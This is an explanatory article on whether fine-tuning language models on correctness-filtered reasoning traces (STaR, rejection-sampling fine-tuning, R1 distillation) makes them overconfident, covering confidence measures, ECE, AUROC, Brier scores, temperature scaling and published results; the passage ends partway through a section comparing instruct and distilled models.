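# Calibration of language models fine-tuned on filtered reasoning traces

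## Filtered reasoning traces and how a model's confidence is measured

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Many models now write out a step-by-step solution, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Developers often teach this skill by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training, on traces written by the model itself or a stronger one. They usually discard the traces that end in a wrong answer first. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Researchers disagree about how training on filtered traces affects calibration, and they do not all measure confidence in the same way.

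Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small model only on solutions that turned out right, and a user asks it how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model subtracts the 499 multiples of 2 and the 199 multiples of 5 from 999 and answers 301. The right answer is 400, because the model subtracted the 99 multiples of 10 twice. The user will probably check the working if the model's confidence in 301 is 30%, but probably not if it is 97%. The fine-tuning data contained no traces that ended in a mistake, which is one reason to expect high confidence, though practice at careful working might also lower the model's confidence when its working goes wrong.

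### How models learn from filtered traces

In the basic procedure, a developer has a model write several traces for each question with a known answer, keeps the traces that reach that answer and fine-tunes on them. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as an objective. For a question x with answer y, the model draws K traces from its own distribution p(r | x). One trace r, picked at random from those that end in y, goes into the training set, and training maximises the average of log p(r | x) over all questions. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so training raises the probability of every token in the kept trace. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives trivial and crucial steps equal weight. Ji and colleagues drew 16 traces per question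 for the filtered version and compared it with an unfiltered version that used one trace per question, whatever its answer.

The loop of generating reasoning traces, filtering them and fine-tuning on those that remain goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They started with GPT-J, a pretrained base model (one that has only learned to predict text) with 6 billion parameters. They put about ten worked examples before each question to show the format, let the model write a trace, and kept the trace if its answer was correct. After fine-tuning, they used the improved model to write new traces and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

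A question that the model never solves adds nothing to such a training set, and Zelikman and colleagues found that over repeated rounds the model eventually stopped solving new problems. They addressed this with "rationalization", in which they showed the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint, had it write a trace leading to that answer, and deleted the hint before training. In part of the training set, the model therefore appears to solve without help questions that it had just failed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model trained this way scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

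Zelikman and colleagues also describe the filter as an approximation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A trace earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training leaves out the wrong traces, so it never directly lowers their probability.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model on the solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, then used that model to sample 100 traces per question. They dropped every trace with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept only one of the traces that used the same list of equations. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the remaining traces and the original solutions.

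This filter narrows the data considerably. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model got 53.3 of its 100 samples per question right, but those contained only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. The 33-billion-parameter model got 88.7 right, with 2.78 distinct lists. RFT raised the smaller model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% but did not improve the larger model's. Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger model's result mainly to its lack of varied traces.

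Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, treat STaR and RFT as two names for one method. They note that later versions differ in whether each round restarts from the original model or continues from the last one. Over the first ten rounds on a set of science questions, they found that hard questions entered training once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. A filter on final answers thus selects questions as well as traces, and favours those the model could already answer.

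In trace distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes the traces and a student learns from them. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses "rejection fine-tuning" for filtered samples from a teacher such as GPT-4. The distinction matters in a study of confidence because a model in RFT trains on text it was already fairly likely to write, while a student may be copying reasoning it could not have produced.

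The best-known student models are the R1-Distill models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Their training set has 804,745 examples, of which 395,285 are mathematics, 211,129 are code, about 20,000 are science and logic, and 177,812 are general requests such as writing and translation. For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek-AI sampled several responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones. The teacher was an intermediate version of R1, taken after the first stage of its reinforcement learning, rather than the released model.

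Six students learned from this set. Five started from pretrained base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The largest started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an instruct model, meaning one already trained to follow instructions. The starting model matters for any before-and-after comparison. For example, *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students with the instruct versions of Qwen2.5, although these students started from the base versions. The paper also includes a separate test of students that did start from instruct models.

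### What the filters test

A filter on the final answer does not test the reasoning, so a trace with two errors that cancel out will pass. Koh and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning in traces with correct answers, and found 9% more of it on average when their sampling favoured hard questions. Yuan and colleagues' check on the arithmetic of each step is stricter, but it only catches calculation errors. It would not catch the mistake of the model that answered 301, because 999 − 499 − 199 is 301.

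The test of the final answer also varies. In the R1 data, a rule could check many answers against a reference. For others, DeepSeek-AI had another of its language models, DeepSeek-V3, compare the response with the reference, so some "correct" labels are a model's judgment. DeepSeek-AI also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The general requests, a little over a fifth of the set, were not sampled and filtered for correct answers in this way. DeepSeek-AI partly reused older data for them, and human annotators checked the outputs where it had added reasoning.

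Some well-known datasets are not filtered for correctness. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, each with a trace from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model, and cut them to 1,000. They first removed examples with technical faults or bad formatting, then every question that either of two Qwen2.5 instruct models could solve, which left 24,496. They sampled from these across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. They deliberately kept traces with wrong answers because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. Their automatic grader judged 53.6% of the traces in the final set correct, and 63.0% in a follow-up set.

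The s1 filter is almost the opposite of STaR's. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the two Qwen models used in the filter, so their student trained only on questions it had got wrong, whereas a model in the STaR loop without hints trains only on questions it got right.

Other sets fall in between. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used every response DeepSeek-R1 gave to 920 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and 85.4% of those responses were correct. In *RARE* (2025), the teacher gets up to eight attempts at a question. If all eight are wrong, the most concise one still goes into the training set, except in the larger sets, which include only correct answers. A student "distilled from reasoning traces" may therefore have trained on a set in which none, about one in seven, or nearly half of the final answers were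 wrong. Claims about how filtering changes confidence need to specify this proportion.

### Four readings of one answer

A model's confidence in the answer 301 from the opening example can be measured in at least four ways. The scores below are invented, but each is typical of its kind.

**Token-level confidence** comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

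P(response | question) = π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(a_T)

where π(aₜ) is the probability of token t given everything before it. Suppose the trace is 200 tokens long and its tokens have a typical probability of 0.98. The product is then about 0.02, which mostly reflects the length of the trace. Taking the typical value per token instead gives 0.98. A third option is to look only at the tokens of the final answer. These come out near 0.99, since by then the trace already contains the line "500 − 199 = 301" and the model only has to copy it. All three are token-level confidence, and a study needs to state which one it uses.

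Confidence in free-form answers is also hard to measure because the probability is spread over different wordings of the same answer ("Washington", "George Washington"). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoid this by listing the options with letters in the prompt and reading the probability of each letter. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns the prediction of the next token, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether the answer to a question is right. Semantic calibration is the relevant kind for a reasoning model.

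**Self-check probability** comes from a follow-up question. The prompt contains the problem, the trace and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, yes or no. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, compute

c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model puts 0.54 on "yes", 0.06 on "no" and the rest on other words, then c is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. Kadavath and colleagues call this kind of score P(True), and they also tried showing the model several of its own samples before asking about one of them. They note that the model cannot distinguish its own text from text that someone else put in the prompt. In the self-check, the model is therefore judging the answer it is shown, and it might give 301 the same score if someone else had written it.

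**Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes out. Zeng and colleagues ask for a best guess and a score from 0% to 100%, so the model might write 301 and then 95%. They also tried a scale from 0 to 1, and a two-round version in which the model first answers and then rates its answer. Because the number is generated text, a second run can produce a different one. Zeng and colleagues call this number "verbalized confidence", but Yeom and colleagues use the same term for the self-check probability, so results under that label are not always comparable.

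**Sampling agreement** measures confidence by how often repeated runs give the same answer, without using what the model reports about itself. If the user asks a question ten times and six traces end in 301, three in 400 and one in 500, the agreement score for 301 is 0.6. Taking the most common answer as the final one is called majority voting or self-consistency. Yeom and colleagues do this with 10 and 30 samples, and in another version they weight each vote by its self-check probability. The method requires one run per sample and works only when a program can compare the answers.

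A formula in Ji and colleagues' paper helps to explain how the same model can score 0.99 on the answer tokens and 0.6 on agreement. The probability that the model gives answer y to question x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | r, x)

summed over all possible traces r. Agreement among samples estimates the left-hand side. The probability of the answer tokens after one finished trace is a single p(y | r, x) from the right-hand side, and it is close to 1 for nearly any trace that ends in a clear conclusion. Nothing in it registers that another trace would have reached 400.

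### Scoring confidence against the truth

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

No finite test can check this for every p, so the usual approach is to sort the answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

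ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.70. If 48 of the first group are right, accuracy in that bin is 0.80, a gap of 0.15. If 20 of the second group are right, accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17.

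This model is overconfident in both bins, but the ECE alone does not show this because it ignores the sign of each gap. If 36 of the 40 answers at 0.70 had been right, the model would be underconfident by 0.20 in that bin. The ECE would still be 0.17, even though average confidence (0.85) and overall accuracy (0.84) would nearly agree.

ECE can also be sensitive to how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues and Yeom and colleagues divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Because of this sensitivity, Zeng and colleagues report both ECE and a variant with equally filled bins. On factual questions, they compute calibration only over the questions a model attempts, so a model that often abstains (declines to give a definite answer) is scored on different questions from one that never does.

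Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. Suppose the model gave all 100 answers in the worked example a confidence of 0.68, its overall accuracy. The answers would all fall in one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help the user decide which answers to check.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The worked example has 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which make 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 960 pairs and the two tie in 976, so the AUROC is (960 + 488) / 2,176,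 or about 0.67. The model that always gives 0.68 ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The table shows the three measures for the same 100 answers under four sets of confidence scores.

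| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 60 answers, 0.70 on 40 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.226 |
| 0.68 on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.218 |
| 0.78 on 60, 0.59 on 40 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.200 |
| 0.80 on 60, 0.50 on 40 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.196 |

A constant confidence of 0.68 has a better Brier score and ECE than the original scores, although it doesn't distinguish between answers. The original scores contain some information about which answers are correct, but their overconfidence raises the Brier score more than that information lowers it. The corrected scores, in the last row, are the best of the four.

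### Temperature scaling

The third row of the table shows the result of temperature scaling, a standard fix for miscalibration popularized by Guo and colleagues. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by one number T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's choice and accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other method in the broader family of linear rescalings has this property.

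To find T, a developer collects fresh questions with known answers, the calibration set, and picks the value that gives the true outcomes the highest probability. The search is easy because the loss is convex in 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global one. If the scores in the worked example are self-check probabilities over "yes" and "no", the best T for those 100 answers is about 2.3. It turns 0.95 into 0.78 and 0.70 into 0.59, which lowers the ECE from 0.17 to 0.05. The ECE does not reach zero because the answers at 0.70 were right only half the time, and no finite T lowers 0.70 to 0.50.

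The AUROC stays at 0.67 throughout because, with two options, changing T never alters which of two answers has the higher score. With many options, as in the probabilities of ordinary tokens, the ranking of answers can shift a little. This makes temperature scaling useful for comparing models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends it for removing differences in general confidence level that can hide other trends, and Yeom and colleagues report ECE both before and after it. Fitting T will undo most of the damage if fine-tuning has only made a model more confident across the board, but it can't help if fine-tuning has mixed up the ranking of right and wrong answers.

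Temperature is also the name of a setting that users choose when a model generates text. The arithmetic is the same, but this setting controls how much the samples vary, so it directly affects sampling agreement. Near a temperature of zero, the model writes the same trace every time, so ten samples agree perfectly whether the answer is 301 or 400.

Fitting T only works if the calibration set contains some mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro show that when every answer in the set is right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted model ends up with a confidence of 1 in everything. Traces filtered for correct answers are such a set, so a developer who fitted T on them would make the model certain of 301. As a simple safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any T below 1.

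## The case that training on correct traces alone makes models overconfident

Yeom and colleagues argue that a model trained only on successes never learns what failure looks like. Their paper introduces EpiCaR, a method that also trains on the wrong traces. They describe STaR and similar loops as "positive-only" feedback, in which the model sees reasoning that leads to right answers but "never encounters the decision boundary between correct and incorrect paths". The model's uncertainty about a step in a proof reflects a lack of knowledge rather than chance, and the discarded traces held the evidence about where its knowledge runs out. They expect such a model to settle on a narrow range of outputs and become highly confident in flawed reasoning.

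Zelikman and colleagues noted that STaR amplifies whatever reasoning gets the right answers on its training set. We can derive mathematically how this amplification changes the model's probabilities on the training questions, but we have to measure whether it makes the model overconfident on new ones.

### What the filter does to the model's probabilities

Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each trace in the training set. Each trace r for question x contributes ∇ log p(r | x) to the update, where the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises log p(r | x) fastest.

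Suppose the developer keeps every trace, right or wrong. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that the expected update is then zero. Each trace turns up with probability p(r | x), and p × ∇ log p is the same as ∇p, so

Σ p(r | x) ∇ log p(r | x) = Σ ∇p(r | x) = ∇ Σ p(r | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible traces always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise the total. Training on a finite set of samples will still change the model a little, but not in any consistent direction. This holds only for exact samples from the model. Common shortcuts, such as training on each sample twice, can raise confidence even without a filter.

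A correctness filter changes the target of training. Let P(correct | x) be the model's total probability of writing a trace that ends in the right answer. The kept traces follow the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, in which each correct trace has probability p(r | x) / P(correct | x) and each wrong trace has probability zero. Summing over the correct traces only, the expected update is

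Σ [p(r | x) / P(correct | x)] ∇ log p(r | x) = ∇P(correct | x) / P(correct | x) = ∇ log P(correct | x)

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) derive the same result in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* by treating the trace as a hidden variable that links the question to the answer. Training on filtered traces therefore pushes up the probability of a correct answer, and stops doing so only when that probability reaches 1.

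The previous section's question, how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, illustrates this. Six samples in ten ended in 301, three in the correct 400 and one in 500. Suppose the model has one trace for each wrong answer and two for the right one, and can adjust each trace's logit separately. The gradient for each logit is then the trace's target probability minus its current probability.

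| Trace | Current probability | Target after filtering | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the multiples of 2 and 5, adds back those of 10, gets 400 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.47 |
| Counts numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, gets 400 | 0.10 | 0.33 | +0.23 |
| Subtracts the multiples of 10 twice, gets 301 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Ignores the multiples of 5, gets 500 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The wrong traces lose probability even though they never appear in the training data, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Without the filter, each trace's target probability would equal its current probability, and every gradient would be zero.

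The two correct traces keep their ratio of two to one, so in this idealized setting the filter doesn't favor one correct solution over another. For reinforcement learning, which raises P(correct | x) directly, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct trace unless training also rewards variety. Their proof shows only that such a model is optimal, and a model that divides all its probability among several correct traces is right just as often. In both cases, the model gives the right answer a probability of 1.

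### From training questions to new ones

A model can justifiably be certain about a training question, because the filter has checked the trace against the reference answer. If the model now gives the correct answer every time, it is calibrated on that question when its confidence is 1. But the same parameters also produce its answers to other questions. If fine-tuning improves the model's skill, its accuracy on new questions will rise along with its confidence, but if fine-tuning mostly concentrates probability on traces the model already favored, only its confidence will rise.

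Suppose the model must count the positive integers below 1000 that are divisible by neither of two numbers. It has learned from the kept traces to subtract the multiples of each number and add back the multiples of their product. This rule works for 2 and 5, and for any other pair with no common factor, so traces that use it on such pairs pass the filter. If a user then asks about 2 and 4, the model adds back the 124 multiples of 8 instead of the 249 multiples of 4, and answers 375 instead of 500. This question differs from the one about 2 and 5 by one digit, so the model may be nearly as confident in each step as it was in training. A failed attempt at a question like this, marked as wrong, would have shown where the rule fails, but the filter removes it.

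Ma and colleagues make the same point more generally. A model's logits change smoothly with its input, so a model that is nearly certain on one question will also be nearly certain on questions close to it, even though correctness can flip when a single digit changes.

Phan and colleagues found that STaR can produce extreme certainty on training questions. They ran it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks, most with only 150 training examples. They used Google's PaLM 2-M and tuned a set of vectors placed before the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. By the end of training, the average loss over a whole trace was below 0.06 on every task and below 0.01 on 19 of them. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 94% and 99% for the entire trace, compared with about 2% for the 200-token trace in the previous section. On held-out questions, the STaR models were right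 62% of the time. Phan and colleagues did not measure confidence on those questions, so the result shows conditions for overconfidence but does not establish that the models were overconfident. They attribute the near-certainty to STaR's practice of training many times on one fixed set of traces, which is easy to memorize when the set is small.

The direct evidence that certainty spreads to wrong answers comes from reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a method that samples groups of responses and rewards the correct ones. They tested it on the 2024 AIME competition problems, sampling eight responses to each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 over training. Positive calibration error, or ECE computed only over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These results may not hold for a round or two of fine-tuning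 on filtered traces, because reinforcement learning also directly lowers the probability of wrong traces and draws new samples throughout training.

### Which questions survive the filter

The filter also changes which questions the model trains on. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of questions that the model solves with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the developer samples four traces per question.

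| Chance of solving the question | Average number of kept traces | Chance that no trace is kept | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 66% | 7% |

On average, the model answers these questions correctly in half of its attempts. But the average kept trace comes from a question that the model solves 71% of the time, and about two-thirds of the hardest questions contribute no traces. If the model's overall confidence adapts to this mix, it will be too high for the full set of questions.

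Phan and colleagues give the mathematical form of this effect. The number of traces kept for a question is proportional to P(correct | x), so the question contributes P(correct | x) × ∇ log P(correct | x) to the update, which equals ∇P(correct | x). They argue that this weighting causes training to neglect questions the model cannot yet solve. In their experiments, STaR found no correct trace for 8.4% of the training questions in BIG-Bench Hard and 19.8% in GSM8K. Their method, which keeps the last correct trace for each question in memory and weights questions more evenly, left out fewer than 2% in both.

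The easiest questions make up a smaller share of the update than of the training set, however, because a kept trace moves the model less when the model was already likely to be right. In the simple setting of the earlier table, the gradient on the correct traces' logits adds up to 1 − P(correct | x) per kept trace. Questions that the model solves 90%, 50% and 10% of the time therefore contribute 3.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The questions solved half the time have the most influence, and their discarded traces would also be the most informative about the line between right and wrong reasoning.

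This fits an experiment by Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STAR*, on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They sampled 100 answers to each question. Training only on questions the model got right between 12.5% and 87.5% of the time gave slightly higher accuracy than training on all the questions, while training only on the easier or only on the harder ones gave much lower accuracy. They trained on pairs of right and wrong answers and measured accuracy, not calibration.

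In real training sets the imbalance can be severe. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined part of MetaMathQA, a popular set of synthetic solutions to problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset with five difficulty levels. The hardest level had the most original problems, but after filtering, 51.1% of those problems had no new solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled 50 responses to each of their training questions and found that 61% of the responses belonged to questions the model had solved either every time or never. A filter would remove all the responses to questions the model never solved, and the model would learn almost nothing from the responses to questions it always solved.

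Developers can correct the imbalance by sampling hard questions more. Tong and colleagues sampled each question until it had a set number of correct traces or reached a limit on attempts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples every question twice, the unsolved ones 10 more times, and those still unsolved another 100 times. A model with a 0.1 chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 112 attempts less than once in 100,000 times.

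This restores the missing questions but doesn't address the concern about certainty. The developer may have discarded nine wrong traces to find the one used in training, and the training data doesn't show this. Training then pushes the model's confidence towards 1 on a question where 0.1 was accurate. The higher confidence will be accurate if the model learns to solve such questions reliably, but it will be too high on similar questions if the model learns only that one solution.

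### Three rounds of STaR on MATH

Yeom and colleagues tested the prediction on six pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Llama-3 family and three from Qwen-3. They trained each model with three rounds of STaR on MATH, then had it answer the test problems and measured its self-check probability. They also tested the models on GSM8K, which none of them had trained on in this experiment. The table gives each figure before and after STaR.

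| Model | MATH accuracy | MATH ECE | MATH AUROC | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.525 → 0.491 | 3.5% → 3.5% | 0.841 → 0.840 | 0.545 → 0.478 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.555 → 0.562 | 14.9% → 17.1% | 0.303 → 0.284 | 0.527 → 0.497 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.544 → 0.570 | 31.4% → 32.2% | 0.329 → 0.338 | 0.565 → 0.561 |
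| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.408 → 0.430 | 77.3% → 78.5% | 0.445 → 0.541 | 0.490 → 0.493 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.676 → 0.765 | 85.1% → 86.1% | 0.364 → 0.099 | 0.611 → 0.693 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.727 → 0.710 | 85.9% → 88.0% | 0.215 → 0.215 | 0.654 → 0.678 |

Yeom and colleagues write that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost", but the results in the table are mixed. On MATH, ECE rose sharply for one model, rose slightly for two and fell slightly for three. AUROC, which should fall if models lose the ability to tell right reasoning from wrong, rose for four of the six. On GSM8K, ECE rose for two models and fell or stayed the same for the other four. They also tested the two 8-billion-parameter models on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. AUROC fell from 0.551 to 0.523 for Llama and from 0.622 to 0.577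 for Qwen, but ECE after temperature scaling barely changed.

The best evidence for the argument comes from Qwen-3-4B, whose ECE on MATH nearly tripled after STaR training. The increase does not look like an accident of one training run. Yeom and colleagues averaged the weights of the starting model and the STaR model in different proportions. As the STaR model's share increased from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, ECE rose at every step, from 0.093 to 0.102, 0.143, 0.191, 0.240 and 0.273. Temperature scaling lowered the STaR model's ECE to 0.154, still above the starting model's 0.093.

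However, the same model's ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.364 to 0.099. The starting model answered 85% of the GSM8K questions correctly, and confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence could have added at most about 0.15 to its ECE. The rest of the 0.364 must have come from underconfidence. STaR probably made this model more likely to answer "yes" in general, which would hurt calibration on MATH, where most answers were wrong, and help on GSM8K, where most were right.

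This reading supports part of Yeom and colleagues' argument, since training on successes apparently raised the model's confidence. It doesn't support the part about the boundary between right and wrong reasoning, because AUROC rose on both tests, meaning the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Its overall confidence was too high for hard questions, which is a less serious fault than being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

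Qwen-3-1.7B shows the opposite error. Its ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.445 to 0.541 while its accuracy was about 78%. By the same reasoning, overconfidence can explain at most 0.21 of the 0.541, so the model was mainly underconfident after STaR.

The results for the three Llama models are weak evidence either way. The models solved between 3% and 13% of the MATH problems, so the filter left them few traces to learn from, and their accuracy on MATH changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. A model that fine-tuning hardly changed will also keep its calibration. Llama-3-1B was already extremely overconfident. An ECE of 0.841 at 3% accuracy implies an average confidence of at least 0.8, so STaR had little room to make it worse. Sumit and colleagues had the same problem with their starting model, which had an average confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.573, and they calibrated it first so that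 later changes would show.

The choice of confidence signal also limits the test. STaR's training data contain no self-check questions, so the mathematics makes a direct prediction about the probability of the final answer, which sampling agreement estimates, but not about the probability of "yes". Yeom and colleagues also measured agreement, over 30 samples for each of 500 MATH problems. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.123 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.077 to 0.101 for Qwen-3-8B. It fell from 0.084 to 0.046 for Llama-3-3B and changed by less than 0.01 for the other three. The two largest Qwen models, which were among the most accurate, therefore moved in the predicted direction on the signal to which the argument applies most directly.

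### Measurements after a single round

Many developers fine-tune on filtered traces once rather than in a loop. The studies that measure calibration before and after a single round all differ from plain RFT, either in the source of the traces or in what else the model trained on.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come closest to testing this claim, but their result points the other way. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks. For the open-ended ones, including GSM8K, they used only the correct traces the model wrote itself. Average ECE over the seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. But the training data also included self-check versions of the tasks, so the model practiced judging answers as well as producing them. Its earlier training had also ended with reinforcement learning, which Xie and colleagues blame for its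 overconfidence. The fine-tuning may therefore have corrected that overconfidence in a way that filtered traces alone would not have.

Xie and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning should calibrate a model as long as the training data are representative of the task. This is a serious objection to the idea that a model must see failures to be calibrated. An image classifier also trains only on correct labels, and nobody expects that alone to make it overconfident. Filtered traces are arguably representative in their answers, since the data should contain the correct answer, but not in their questions, because filtering removes the hard ones. On this view, losing hard questions would threaten calibration more than leaving out wrong traces.

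In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. They measured the model's token-level confidence at the start of its response, before any reasoning, and tested how well it separated the problems the model would solve from those it would not. Average AUROC over four mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.594 to 0.526, close to chance. The model became worse at recognizing which problems were beyond it, which is the kind of loss Yeom and colleagues describe.

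Most of that drop came from one benchmark, the 2025 AIME problems, where AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.520. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a few can move the figure a lot. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, AUROC fell from 0.613 to 0.580. Li and colleagues also found that confidence during the reasoning stayed higher on correct traces than on wrong ones for most of the trace. Although the fine-tuned model had trained on no wrong answers, its confidence still gave some indication of when its reasoning was going wrong.

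Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report that repeated self-improvement leads to growing overconfidence, but in most of their experiments the model revised its answers through prompting, without training. When they fine-tuned on a dataset made for teaching self-correction, ECE improved for Llama-2-7B-chat but got worse for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They suggest that the dataset did not suit the second model, which already reasoned well.

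Mixed results like these are common in fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares confidence after the first and final epochs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. Confidence became less reliable in 110 of them, about half, and only two of those changes were statistically significant. The small rises and falls in Yeom and colleagues' table are what one would expect from any fine-tuning, and only the change in Qwen-3-4B clearly stands out.

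## The case that training on reasoning traces improves calibration

Most of the changes that Yeom and colleagues measured after STaR were small. Zeng and colleagues found much larger changes in the opposite direction after trace distillation. On AIME problems, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters had less than a third of the ECE of its instruct counterpart, and its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

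The distilled model also solved nearly seven times as many problems. A model that assigns 85% confidence to every answer will look better calibrated as its accuracy climbs towards 85%, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The case for trace training therefore depends on how much of the calibration improvement remains after accounting for accuracy.

### Instruct and distilled models on reasoning benchmarks

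Zeng and colleagues compared models that share an architecture but differ in their later training. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, they tested an instruct model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, and a distilled model, R1-Distill. The instruct models were trained with general fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to align their behavior with human preferences. The study also included two models that other developers had built by applying reinforcement learning to the distilled ones, DeepCoder-14B, trained on coding, and Skywork-OR1-32B, trained on mathematics. The much larger teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, was better calibrated than either distilled model.

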